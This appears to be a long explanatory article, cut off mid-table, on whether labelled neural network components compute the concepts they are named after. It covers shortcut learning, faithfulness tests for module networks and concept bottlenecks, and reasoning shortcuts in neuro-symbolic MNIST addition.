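# Do neural network components trained under a human label compute the concept the label names?

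## What it means for a component to compute the concept it is named after

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Engineers train it by running it on examples, scoring the output, and adjusting the parameters to improve the score. Nobody specifies what the parts between input and output should do, yet people give those parts names. A network that answers questions about pictures may contain a module called "filter red". A network that identifies birds may have a unit called "wing colour", and researchers have fitted language models with detectors called "deception" and subnetworks called "code". Only testing can show whether such a part computes what a reader would take its name to mean.

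A component is any separable part of a network that has a name given by people, called its label. It can be a module, a single unit, a small classifier attached from outside, or a region of parameters. Its activation is the number or list of numbers it outputs for a given input. A component is faithful if its output on each input matches what a person reading the label would expect.

Whether a component computes the concept it is named after depends largely on what the training scores. End-task training scores only the network's final answer, so it never checks the component's own output. In direct supervision, human annotators mark whether the labelled concept is present in each example, and training scores the component's output against their marks. Many systems mix the two. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) minimises the error on the final answer plus λ times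 the error on the named concepts. When λ is zero, this is pure end-task training, and as λ grows, the annotations have more influence.

### How a component gets its label

Some labels come from a component's place in a program. A neural module network turns a question into a short program such as count(filter[black](find[dogs])), in which each operation is a small trained network. A reader would expect find[dogs] to mark every dog in the picture, but training on the end task does not enforce this. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* that a find module working on the phrase "red car" might learn to mark only the red cars. The filter[red] module would then have nothing to do, and the final answer could still be right.

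Labels can also come from annotated examples. The x-ray model of Koh and colleagues has one unit for each of ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs, and training pushes each unit towards radiologists' assessments of that finding. A probe gets its label the same way, but it sits outside the model, which never uses its output. In the method *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes, researchers record the internal activations of a model trained for some other purpose, then train a separate classifier to predict a property from them. If the classifier does well, researchers commonly conclude that the model has learned information relevant to the property.

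Engineers can also name a component after the data they send to it. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses which of several parallel subnetworks, called experts, process each token (a word or piece of a word). If an expert trains mainly on programming text, people will call it the code expert. Similarly, if only text on one topic is allowed to update a region of parameters, people will name the region after that topic. Such a label describes the component's training data but doesn't establish what the component learned from it.

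Finally, an observer can look at a trained network and describe what seems to activate each part. AI models can now write such descriptions of other models' units at scale. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) audited GPT-4's descriptions of single units ("neurons") in the older language model GPT-2 XL, using a sample of 300 from the best-scoring 0.6%. On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the test strings that fitted their description, and only half of the strings that activated them fitted it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of tools that split a network's activations into separate features, treats every such description as a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour. It seems right to treat all labels this way, including those that designers attach in advance.

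### Why a good score does not settle the question

Suppose engineers train a detector under the label "red". In the training pictures, 95% of red objects are circles and 95% of non-red objects are squares. The detector learns to compute "circle" instead, so it outputs "red" for every circle and "not red" for every square. With 500 red and 500 non-red objects in these proportions, it labels 475 of each correctly, which gives it 95% accuracy.

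| Object | Number in training | Number once colour and shape are independent | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 475 | 250 | red | yes |
| Red square | 25 | 250 | not red | no |
| Non-red circle | 25 | 250 | red | no |
| Non-red square | 475 | 250 | not red | yes |

The detector is right on 950 of 1,000 training objects, or 95%. On 1,000 objects where colour and shape vary independently and circles are as common as squares, it is right on 500, which is no better than chance. A detector that does compute "red" but gives a wrong output at random one time in twenty would score 95% on both collections. Neither the training score nor a new test set drawn from the same source as the training pictures can distinguish the two detectors.

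A rule like "circle" here is a shortcut, meaning that it gives the right outputs on the training data without computing the labelled concept. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes an example nearly this simple. A small network was trained to tell stars from moons, with stars always at the top right or bottom left of the picture and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the experimenters controlled for location, its accuracy fell to chance. It had learned to classify the shapes by location, and nothing in the training pictures showed that shape was the intended rule.

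When the true rule scores 100% in training and the shortcut only 95%, as with the red detector, training often finds the true rule. But *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) found that small networks rely on easier clues even when harder ones are more reliable. A five-layer network was given two clues to the right answer, a hard one that was correct 90% of the time and an easy one whose reliability was varied. The network already relied on the easy clue when that clue was correct only 80% of the time. The paper also tested image networks trained on pictures in which colour and shape predicted the answer equally well, and colour was much easier than shape to read from the trained network's activations. So in real image networks, a component labelled "circle" that computes "red" is probably more likely than one labelled "red" that computes "circle".

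Scores on the final answer are even weaker evidence, because whatever comes after the component can adapt to it. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) inserted a layer of named concept units into trained image networks, followed by a newly trained classifier that takes only those units as input. They then replaced the named units with random ones, each a meaningless weighted sum of the network's activations. With enough random units, final accuracy stayed competitive. If the activations vary in only *m* independent ways, *m* or more random sums are usually enough to solve for the activations, so the final classifier can in effect undo the scrambling and answer as before.

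The most telling experiment by Schmalwasser and colleagues used synthetic pictures of coloured, textured shapes in 36 classes, where the true concepts are known. One set of concept units had been trained on visibly different pictures, and the final classifier built on them was 100% accurate. The researchers then replaced that classifier with the correct rule for deriving classes from true concepts, which works only if the units compute the concepts their labels name. Accuracy dropped to 21%. For units trained on an automatic object detector's annotations, it dropped from 100% to 4%, barely above chance.

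### Four tests

If a score on familiar data is too weak to show that a component computes the concept it is named after, another test is needed. Four recur in the research on named components, and they measure different things.

The match test compares a component's output with its label on each input. Its reliability depends on the inputs, which should include cases where the concept or a feature that usually accompanies it appears without the other, such as red squares. A perfect match on every possible input would answer most questions about the component's output, but nobody has every possible input, so the other tests are needed.

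In the dependence test, the experimenter changes the part of the input that the label refers to and holds the rest fixed, then does the reverse. Recolouring a red circle blue should switch a red detector off, and changing the red circle to a red square should have no effect. What should stay constant depends on the claim. The sparse-autoencoder survey notes that a feature for a grammatical contrast should survive a change of words, while a feature for a particular word need not. A component can fail this test even when its outputs fit its label reasonably well. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia successfully in x-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there, so its outputs depended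 on the wrong part of the image.

The containment test checks whether the output carries information beyond the labelled concept. When later parts of the model use this extra information, researchers call it leakage. A unit can usually carry extra information because its output is a number rather than a yes or no. For example, 0.7 and 0.9 may both count as "yes" while the difference between them encodes something else. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes how models often encode additional input information in their concept values this way to improve task performance.

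In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) give an example of units that carry information beyond their labelled concepts despite full annotation. The units are trained on the shape and size of a small white figure, with correct annotations for both. A second classifier, given only those units' outputs, predicts better than chance whether the figure is nearer the top right or the bottom left corner, so the units also carry information about position. Measuring their accuracy on shape and size would not reveal this. A unit can also carry information about only its labelled concept and still match the label badly, as a red detector would if someone flipped its output at random three times in ten. If red objects are mostly circles, even a perfect red detector will predict shape, so an experimenter testing for extra information must first make colour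 and shape vary independently.

In the ablation test, the experimenter disables the component and measures what the model can no longer do. Selectivity is the degree to which this harms the labelled ability and spares the others. The model never uses a probe, so the experimenter instead disables the part of the activations that the probe reads. In a related technique, intervention, the experimenter replaces the component's output with a chosen value and measures the effect on the final answer. For example, if the x-ray model of Koh and colleagues reports a bone spur that a radiologist recognises as an artefact, the radiologist can correct the bone spur unit, and the model recomputes its diagnosis from the corrected value.

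A component fails the ablation test if disabling it does not worsen the model's performance. Koh and colleagues describe a model that predicts the concepts and the final answer side by side from the same image. Its concept outputs can be perfectly accurate, but editing them does not affect the answer, because the model does not use them to compute it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes the accuracy of concept predictions from "intervenability", which is whether the final answers improve as people supply more of the true concepts. Huang and colleagues ran a similar check on individual neurons. They took a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced a supposed year neuron's activation with its value for another input, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role stated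 in their descriptions.

The component also fails if disabling it disrupts too much else. This happens under entanglement, when one component carries or computes several concepts and none of them can be changed alone. Entanglement can occur even when components are mostly wired separately. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built small networks from two modules, each of which received the image of one handwritten digit. To solve the task, each module needed to send the other only one bit, indicating whether its own digit was odd or even. The experimenters trained a decoder to recover the digits from both modules' activations, then blanked one module and measured how much performance fell. Even in networks that a standard measure rated as highly modular, specialisation was weak, and it rose sharply only when almost no connections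 between the modules remained. A module in such a network can identify its own digit correctly and still carry considerable information about the other module's digit.

Passing the ablation test does not guarantee that a component computes the concept it is named after, either. For example, a component labelled "red" might actually detect circles, in a model that can pick out red objects only through that component. Disabling it would remove that ability and might leave everything else intact, even though the component computes "circle".

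Philosophers have proposed a similar list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's 2023 criteria for saying that a model represents a property: its activations carry information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. The 2025 paper rejects the last criterion on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. For named components, the possibility of error seems worth keeping, because a label that no output could contradict would be useless to anyone checking the model. For example, the circle detector's output on a red square is wrong under the label "red" but correct under the label "circle".

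### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Few components will pass all four tests cleanly. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that this is to be expected, because any human-readable account of a network is an approximation, and it is always possible to find an input where the account and the computation differ. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and call for measures of whether an account is faithful enough to be useful, for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs. They also warn against accepting without evidence that a design is "inherently interpretable".

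Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against using human-provided correct answers to measure faithfulness is in tension with the match test. They argue that using such answers rewards a model for doing what people think it should do. That is a fair objection when the aim is to describe how a model reached its decision. But a label is a narrower claim, that this output tracks this human concept, and it is hard to see how to check that without people who can recognise the concept. Subramanian and colleagues, who score modules against human annotations, present their method as an example of the graded approach.

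Grading a component separately on different regions of inputs is often more informative than giving it a single score. The circle detector is 95% accurate overall, but it is always right on red circles and non-red squares and always wrong on red squares and non-red circles. Someone who knows this can safely use the detector where circles are red and squares are not, and ignore it elsewhere.

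## Neural module networks: "find" and "filter" modules trained on final answers

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the neural module network in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (2015) and published the design the following year as *Neural Module Networks*. The design assembles a separate network for each question from a shared set of modules. For the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?", a grammatical parser produces a nested expression, and fixed rules turn each part of the expression into a module. The modules attend[red] and attend[circle] each produce a heatmap over the image, with high values where the named thing should be. Re-attend[above] shifts the circle heatmap upwards, combine[and] keeps the regions where both heatmaps are high, and measure[is] answers yes if any region remains.

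The modules are supposed to compute the concepts their labels name, but the network is trained only on final answers, and this training adjusts all the modules at once. Andreas and colleagues call the labels "a notational convenience" and point out that, before training, nothing makes the cat module recognise cats rather than couches. They expected modules to specialise because many questions share them. The dog module has to work for both "where is the dog?" and "what colour is the dog?", so parameters that suit only one of these questions reduce accuracy on the other.

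In early tests on 244 questions about arrangements of coloured shapes, the network was right 90.6% of the time, against 65.3% for a conventional network and 63.0% for always giving the most common answer. A version trained without the longest questions still answered 89.7% of those correctly. The evidence about the labels themselves was weaker, consisting only of example heatmaps that looked right. A later paper, *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (2018), showed crowdworkers 200 visualised examples from each model and asked whether the reasoning steps were clear, though a step can look clear and still be wrong. It also tested whether people could predict the model's failures.

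### Running "All the dogs are black"

Subramanian and colleagues checked the steps themselves, on photographs and on text. In their photograph task, NLVR2, the model receives two images and a sentence and decides whether the sentence is true of them. With a single image for simplicity, "All the dogs are black" becomes this program:

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

An object detector first proposes 36 boxes in the image, each around a possible object. The module find[dogs] gives every box a probability, which should be high if the box contains a dog. Then filter[black] multiplies each probability by its own score for "black" in that box. The count module turns a set of box probabilities into a number, and equal computes the probability that two such numbers are the same.

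Suppose the image shows a black dog, a brown dog and a sofa, and filter[black] scores the black dog 0.95 and the other two boxes 0.05 each. The table compares a faithful find[dogs] with one that responds only to black dogs. The numbers are illustrative, and the counter just adds the scores.

| Box | Faithful find[dogs] | After filter[black] | find[dogs] that finds only black dogs | After filter[black] |
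|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black dog | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Brown dog | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Sofa | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Count | 1.95 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.91 |

With the faithful module, the counts are about 2 and 1, so the program correctly answers "false". With the other module, both counts are about 1 and the program answers "true", so training on this sentence would push find[dogs] in the right direction. But for the sentence "There is one black dog", the program only compares the filtered count with 1, and a count of 0.91 does about as well as 0.95. Final answers to questions of that form can't be used to distinguish a module that finds dogs from one that finds black dogs. Researchers have since proved that this kind of ambiguity exists in other systems that combine networks with fixed rules.

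Real networks can get even the first sentence right with a faulty module. Subramanian and colleagues show a basic network that correctly answers "false" even though its find[dogs] module misses one of two dogs. The course slides *On Explanations of Question Answering Models* (Villarreal and Ye, 2020) illustrate such a run with counts of 1.8 and 1.2, compared with 2.0 and 1.1 in an ideal run. The answer depends only on whether the two counts differ, and a trained counter can make them differ without relying on find.

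### Scoring the modules one at a time

To measure "module-wise faithfulness", Subramanian and colleagues in effect ran the match test on each module separately. They gave the network the correct ("gold") program for each sentence so that a parser's errors could not be mistaken for a module's. For the image task, they automatically generated gold programs from crowdworkers' written breakdowns of the sentences, 26,311 for training and 5,772 for development. Experts then drew the correct boxes for the find, filter, with-relation and relocate steps in 536 development examples. For text, the researchers used DROP, a set of questions about passages on football games and history, and marked the correct parts of the passage for each module in 215 questions.

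In the image task, a module counts as selecting a box if it gives the box a probability above 0.5. A selected box aligns with an annotated box if the area they share is more than half of the area they cover together. Precision is the fraction of selected boxes that align with an annotated box, recall is the fraction of annotated boxes that align with a selected box, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If find[dogs] selects four boxes, and two of them align with the boxes for two of the three dogs in the picture, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.57. The researchers computed all three scores for each example and then averaged them over examples.

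| Network | Accuracy of final answers | Faithfulness F1, all modules | find | filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, no modules | 71.7% | – | – | – |
| Layer-count (most flexible counter) | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Graph-count, decontextualised words | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Graph-count, pretraining on annotated boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
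| Graph-count, both repairs | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Best score the proposed boxes allow | – | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

All the module networks build on LXMERT, a pretrained image-and-language model. The network with the most flexible counter nearly equals LXMERT on final answers, yet its modules have an average F1 score of 0.11 out of an attainable 0.89. Their precision and recall both average 0.39. F1 is calculated for each example and is never below the lower of that example's precision and recall, so the lower of the two must average 0.11 at most. In a typical example, then, the modules either missed nearly all the correct boxes or selected them along with many wrong ones.

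The absolute scores depend a good deal on how strict the scoring is. The researchers also tried a version of precision that penalises a selected box only if it has essentially no overlap with an annotated one. This raises the least faithful network's score from 0.11 to 0.25 and the most faithful network's from 0.47 to 0.62. Pooling the boxes of all examples before computing F1 gives 0.11 and 0.38, with an upper bound of 0.77. The two networks rank in the same order each time, but even the most faithful one reaches only between half and 70% of the attainable score.

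An average over words also hides large differences between them. The same find module averaged 0.71 when given the word "dogs", but scored 0.29 for "barbell" and 0.05 for "safety pin", so someone who checked it only on dogs would greatly overestimate how well it works.

A text module spreads its probability over the words of a passage. The researchers scored it with a form of cross-entropy that takes −log(probability the module places on the stretch) for each correct stretch of text and adds the results. Lower scores are better. If a passage mentions two touchdowns and find[touchdown] places half its probability on each, it scores 2 ln 2, or about 1.4. If it places 0.998 on the longer touchdown and 0.001 on the other, it scores about 6.9. Even a perfect module can't reach zero when several stretches are correct, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing networks.

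Training on answers and gold programs gave a score of 11.2, where lower is better. The researchers then supervised the outputs of the find-num and find-date modules as well, using automatic rules to work out which numbers and dates they should return. The score improved to 6.5, and the F1 of the final answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. The find and filter modules had no supervision of their own but also improved, find from 13.7 to 7.6 and filter from 16.9 to 10.7.

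### How one module takes over another's work

Much of the low score comes from the counter, Layer-count. It adds up the image features of all the boxes, weighted by the probabilities it receives, and passes the result through further trained layers. With the image features, it can learn to recognise and count the relevant objects itself, and the outputs of find and filter then have little effect on the count. Subramanian and colleagues show a case in which find gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes and the count, three, was still correct. When training scores only the answer, a case like this does little to correct find.

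Sum-count, which adds the probabilities, removes this possibility. It has no parameters, so any error in find directly affects the answer and training corrects it. But it counts overlapping boxes twice, and it counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object. Graph-count uses fewer than 300 parameters to discount overlapping and improbable boxes, and it doesn't receive image features either. Both raised faithfulness to 0.28, but Sum-count lowered accuracy by 2.8 points and Graph-count by 1.6. The text network had a similar problem because its extract-answer module could predict the answer directly from the passage. In networks trained without gold programs, removing this module improved the cross-entropy from 9.5 to 6.9 and lowered the F1 of the answers from 63.5 to 60.8.

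The word vectors that a module receives can also contain information meant for another module. Modern language models represent each word by a vector that depends on the whole sentence. In the phrase "red car", the vector for "car" may therefore contain the information that the car is red, so find[car] can select only red cars before filter[red] is applied. To prevent this, the researchers delete the other words before computing the vector, which they call decontextualising. In one example the sentence mentioned eating, and find[llamas] selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because it was searching for llamas that were eating. Given only the word "llamas", it selected the right boxes. Decontextualised words raised the score of find from 0.31 to 0.38, but accuracy fell by 2.3 points, probably because surrounding words often help a model to recognise an object.

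A module can also take on an operation that the program has no separate module for. The program find-max-num(find[touchdown]) returns the longest touchdown. Without the sorting module find-max-num, find[touchdown] has to select only the longest touchdown, instead of all of them, to get the answer right. The fix is to supply a module for each basic operation. I expect this to matter a lot, but the measurements here are ambiguous.

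A text network without sorting and comparison modules scored 8.4, where lower is better. Subramanian and colleagues describe this as a deterioration. It is worse than the 6.5 of the network with supervised modules, but better than the 11.2 of the network without that supervision.

Before the main task, the researchers pretrained "find" and "filter" on questions such as "Are there any red cars?" from another dataset, GQA, whose annotations show the correct boxes. This supervises the modules directly, though on other images, and doesn't target any one of the routes above. It raised overall faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.36 with no loss of accuracy. Combined with decontextualised words, it raised faithfulness to 0.47, a larger gain than the sum of the two repairs' separate gains. Perhaps pretraining teaches "find" what dogs look like, and decontextualising prevents later training from undoing this.

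*Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence on sorting. Its text network did have a sorting module, but find[field goal] still selected only the longest field goal when the question asked for the longest. The vector for "field goal" came from a sentence containing "longest", so the network could sort before the sorting module ran.

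Gupta and colleagues' fix doesn't require annotated module outputs. "Who kicked the longest field goal?" and "How many field goals were scored?" both use find[field goal], which should return the same stretches of text for both questions. They therefore added a training penalty for any difference between the two outputs. Overall cross-entropy fell from 46.3 to 13.0, and the F1 of the answers rose from 70.3 to 73.5. The cross-entropy figures aren't comparable with those from the earlier study, which used different questions and modules.

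A model can also use a shortcut to be consistent across paired questions, as a smaller experiment on "longest", "shortest" and "how many" questions showed. The researchers paired each question with a constructed one, such as "What were the field goals?". When they did this for only the "longest" and "how many" questions, the cross-entropy fell slightly, from 110.4 to 99.2, because find could return the longest field goal for both questions in a pair. When they included the "shortest" questions as well, it fell to 25.9, and the F1 on counting questions rose from 36.2 to 58.8.

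### Do faithful modules generalise better?

Ideally, a module that really finds dogs would also work in programs that were not in the training data. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on images in three ways. They trained networks on short programs and tested them on long ones, trained on programs with at most one `filter` and tested on programs with two or more, and trained on programs that never combined `filter` and `with-relation` and tested on programs that did. More faithful networks did not do better, and the least faithful one tended to do best.

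In text, the result was the opposite. The researchers trained a network on questions about "maximum" and "greater than" and tested it on questions about "minimum" and "less than". Supervising the module outputs raised F1 from 32.3 to 78.3. Gupta and colleagues also found gains on kinds of program not seen in training. Scores rose from 29.5 to 47.2 on complex arithmetic and from 55.6 to 62.3 on questions that filter events before picking the largest or smallest, although those test sets were small.

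A possible explanation is that the text repairs added information to training, while several of the image repairs removed abilities from the network. A counter with access to the image can make up for a poor find module in a new program as it does in a familiar one. The most faithful image network had no such counter, and its modules were still wrong much of the time. If this is right, faithfulness might help in images once the modules are accurate enough, but the experiments don't establish that.

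Other researchers have studied what makes modules specialise, mostly by testing networks' final answers on new combinations. Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, used pictures of scattered letters and digits and questions such as "Is there a letter A left of a letter B?". In the hardest version, each left-hand character appeared with only one right-hand character in training, and the test used all the other pairs. A network with one module for each of the question's two characters and a third module to relate them made almost no errors. A network that connected the same kind of modules in a chain did barely better than chance.

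The researchers had assigned words to modules by hand. When the network had to learn this assignment from final answers, its error on the hardest version averaged 27%, and the runs that generalised well were the ones in which different modules specialised in different characters. When each character had two partners in the training data instead of one, nine runs out of ten were almost perfect. So training on final answers can sometimes lead modules to specialise sensibly, and slightly more varied training data can greatly improve the results.

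Generalisation also depends on how the designer divides the work among modules. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) improved generalisation substantially by tuning the degree of modularity, especially in the part that first processes the image. *Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering* (2022) compared networks with the same number of modules and found that generalisation fell sharply when the modules did not specialise in particular sub-tasks. The results also depended on whether the sub-tasks assigned to each module were similar in meaning or grouped at random.

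*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) derives a mathematical version of the result for simple linear networks. In one of its datasets, eight objects differ in size, shape and colour, and each has a unique position. A network can produce part of the correct output either by using the three shared features or by memorising the answer for each object from its position. If it learns from the shared features alone, four of the eight objects are enough to determine the rule 91% of the time. Ordinary networks never learned to rely on the shared features alone, and modular networks did so only when the division into modules separated those features perfectly from the rest. A find[car] module that receives some information about "red" violates this kind of condition.

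None of this shows whether a label is right. A module labeled "dog" that also responds to wolves would still work in new combinations with other modules if the test pictures contained few wolves, and only comparing its outputs with annotated ones would reveal the error.

### When a language model writes the program

*Recursive Visual Programming* (2023) notes that module networks were hard to train on real-world data, particularly when each module's output was expected to be interpretable. Newer systems mostly avoid the problem by not training the modules together. In VisProg, described in *Visual Programming* (2022), a language model writes a program and an interpreter runs it line by line, calling ready-made vision models and displaying each step's input and output. A similar system, ViperGPT, writes Python. For "How many black cats are in the image?", find('cat') calls an object detector,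 verify_property('cat', 'black') checks each detected cat against the text, and ordinary code counts the results.

This design avoids the ways in which find and filter went wrong. The counter is a line of code with no access to the image, the detector receives only the word "cat", and nobody adjusts the detector to improve the final answer. If engineers later tuned such modules on final answers, training would again reward some of the same errors.

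A program can still bypass its specifically named modules by passing a whole question to a general-purpose model. ViperGPT, for example, can call BLIP-2, a vision-language model that answers questions about images on its own. Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023), in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, tested ViperGPT with modules removed. With BLIP-2 as its only module, ViperGPT kept 95% of its performance on questions with free-form answers and did better on multiple choice than with all its modules. The more specifically named modules therefore added little on these benchmarks.

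ViperGPT without BLIP-2 kept 84% of its performance on free-form answers and 87% on multiple choice, which Khandelwal and colleagues take to mean that other modules can replace it. The 84% figure comes from answers graded by a language model. Under the benchmarks' own scoring, which requires matching words, removing BLIP-2 cut the score from 37.2 to 7.7 on one set of questions and from 39.5 to 4.9 on another. Khandelwal and colleagues give good reasons to distrust word matching, which, for example, rejects "riding a horse" when the expected answer is "horseback riding". But the two scoring methods give such different results that it seems uncertain how redundant the modules are.

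These are ablation tests, so they don't show whether a module's outputs are correct. Other checks test the whole program. *PropTest* (2024) automatically generates tests for the code, such as whether it returns the right type of answer. In *VisualCoding* (2026), a language model revises its programs using feedback from running them, and a rule fitted on training examples then determines whether to adopt a program's answer on a new image.

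The closest equivalents to Subramanian and colleagues' test are manual error analyses, which are smaller and start from the system's mistakes. *A Stepwise Distillation Learning Strategy for Non-differentiable Visual Programming Frameworks* (2023) inspected 100 examples and traced most of VisProg's errors to the vision modules. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) inspected 100 examples from each of three datasets and found very few faulty programs. In one case, the question was whether the picture contained a laptop or a chair made of plastic. The program was correct and located both objects, but the question-answering module gave a probability of 0.69 to "no" on whether the laptop was plastic, and the final answer was wrong.

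## Neuro-symbolic models: correct sums from misread digits

In module networks, a trained counter could make up for a poor find module. A neuro-symbolic model has no such trained part, because a network converts the input into symbols and fixed rules of logic or arithmetic compute the answer from those symbols alone. The standard test case is MNIST addition, which uses the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The model receives two images, say a 3 and a 5, and assigns a probability to each possible value of each digit. The rule of addition then turns these into probabilities for the sum. The labels are the names of the digits, so a reader would expect the output called "3" to be high when the image shows a 3.

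Training usually scores only the sum. DeepProbLog, a widely used system, calculates the probability that the sum is 8 by adding the probabilities of all the digit pairs that make 8, and training raises this total. The score doesn't favour 3 + 5 over 2 + 6, so only other training examples can push the network towards the right digits.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) shows that that pressure can be too weak. The paper is about "reasoning shortcuts", a term from *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) for cases in which a model gets the best possible training score with the wrong symbols. An overview, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), gives a small example in which the training data contain only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 computes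 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, so it gets both sums right and all four digits wrong. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings fit the data, and one of them is correct.

### Counting the readings that fit

Let c be the true symbols in an input, β(c) the answer that the rules give for them, and α(c) the symbols that the network outputs instead. A reading α is a reasoning shortcut if it changes at least one symbol and

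β(α(c)) = β(c) for every combination c in the training data.

Marconato and colleagues prove that the number of readings satisfying this equation equals the number of ways to get the best training score with definite symbols. The proof assumes that the image determines the true symbols and that the symbols determine the answer. One of these readings is correct and the others are shortcuts.

The smallest example is XOR, a rule that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. If one network reads each handwritten bit separately, there are only four possible readings:

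| Reading | Answer for 0, 0 | Answer for 0, 1 | Answer for 1, 0 | Answer for 1, 1 | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (0 as 0, 1 as 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Flip (0 as 1, 1 as 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Everything as 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Everything as 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

The flipped reader still gives the correct answer for every input, even though it misreads every bit. More data can't help, because the table already covers every possible input. A network that processes both images at once can fit the table in even more ways. It can read 0, 0 as either 0, 0 or 1, 1, and each of the other three inputs also has two readings that give the correct answer. That makes 16 ways to read the full set of inputs, and 15 of them are shortcuts.

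Addition is safer than XOR when the training data include pairs of the same digit. If two 7s appear with the sum 14, a network that reads each image separately must satisfy α(7) + α(7) = 14, so it has to read 7 as 7. Pairs of any other digit d fix its reading in the same way, through α(d) + α(d) = 2d. Under XOR, a pair of identical bits gives 0 whether they are 0s or 1s, so such pairs don't determine how the network reads either bit.

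Restricting the training pairs brings the shortcuts back. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, discuss a task called MNIST-Half, which uses only the digits 0 to 4 and the pairs 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The first pair fixes 0 and the second then fixes 1, but three readings of the remaining digits fit:

| 2, 3 and 4 read as | Sum for 2 and 3 | Sum for 2 and 4 |
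|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| 3, 2 and 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| 4, 1 and 2 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

Adding the pair 2 + 2 would eliminate both wrong readings. Requiring different digits to have different readings would also eliminate them, because the second row maps both 2 and 4 to 3, and the third maps both 1 and 3 to 1. But that requirement would not rule out a shortcut that only swaps symbols, like the XOR flip.

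Engineers can count the readings before they train anything. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, provide a program for this as part of rsbench, a collection of tasks that are prone to shortcuts. Suppose three units each read a different one of three bits, and each unit either copies its bit, flips it, always outputs 0 or always outputs 1. This allows 6 × 4³ = 384 readings. If the training data cover all inputs, 6 of them fit the rule "all three bits are 1" and 24 fit three-bit XOR. With a single training example, 192 fit XOR. (All these counts include the correct reading.)

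For large sets of rules, finding out whether a shortcut exists can be hard. Takemura and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly. They also construct rules for which swapping any two symbols would change some answer, but which still allow a shortcut where several symbols trade places in a cycle, so checking every pair of symbols is not enough.

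### How often training finds a shortcut

A count shows that wrong readings are possible, but training might still produce the right one. Marconato and colleagues tested this on MNIST-EvenOdd, an addition task with only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with even digits and eight with odd. They compared DeepProbLog with Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, which instead penalise a network for breaking the rules. They also trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes in which the model has to identify 21 named conditions and derive the permitted actions. The table adds two of the rsbench results from Bortolotti and colleagues, one on patterns of coloured shapes and one on synthetic traffic scenes.

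| Task | System | F1 of answers | F1 of symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 85.1% | 0.1% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Semantic Loss | 99.3% | 0.2% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1% | 0.3% |
| Real driving scenes | DeepProbLog | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| Coloured shapes (rsbench) | DeepProbLog | 87% | 25% |
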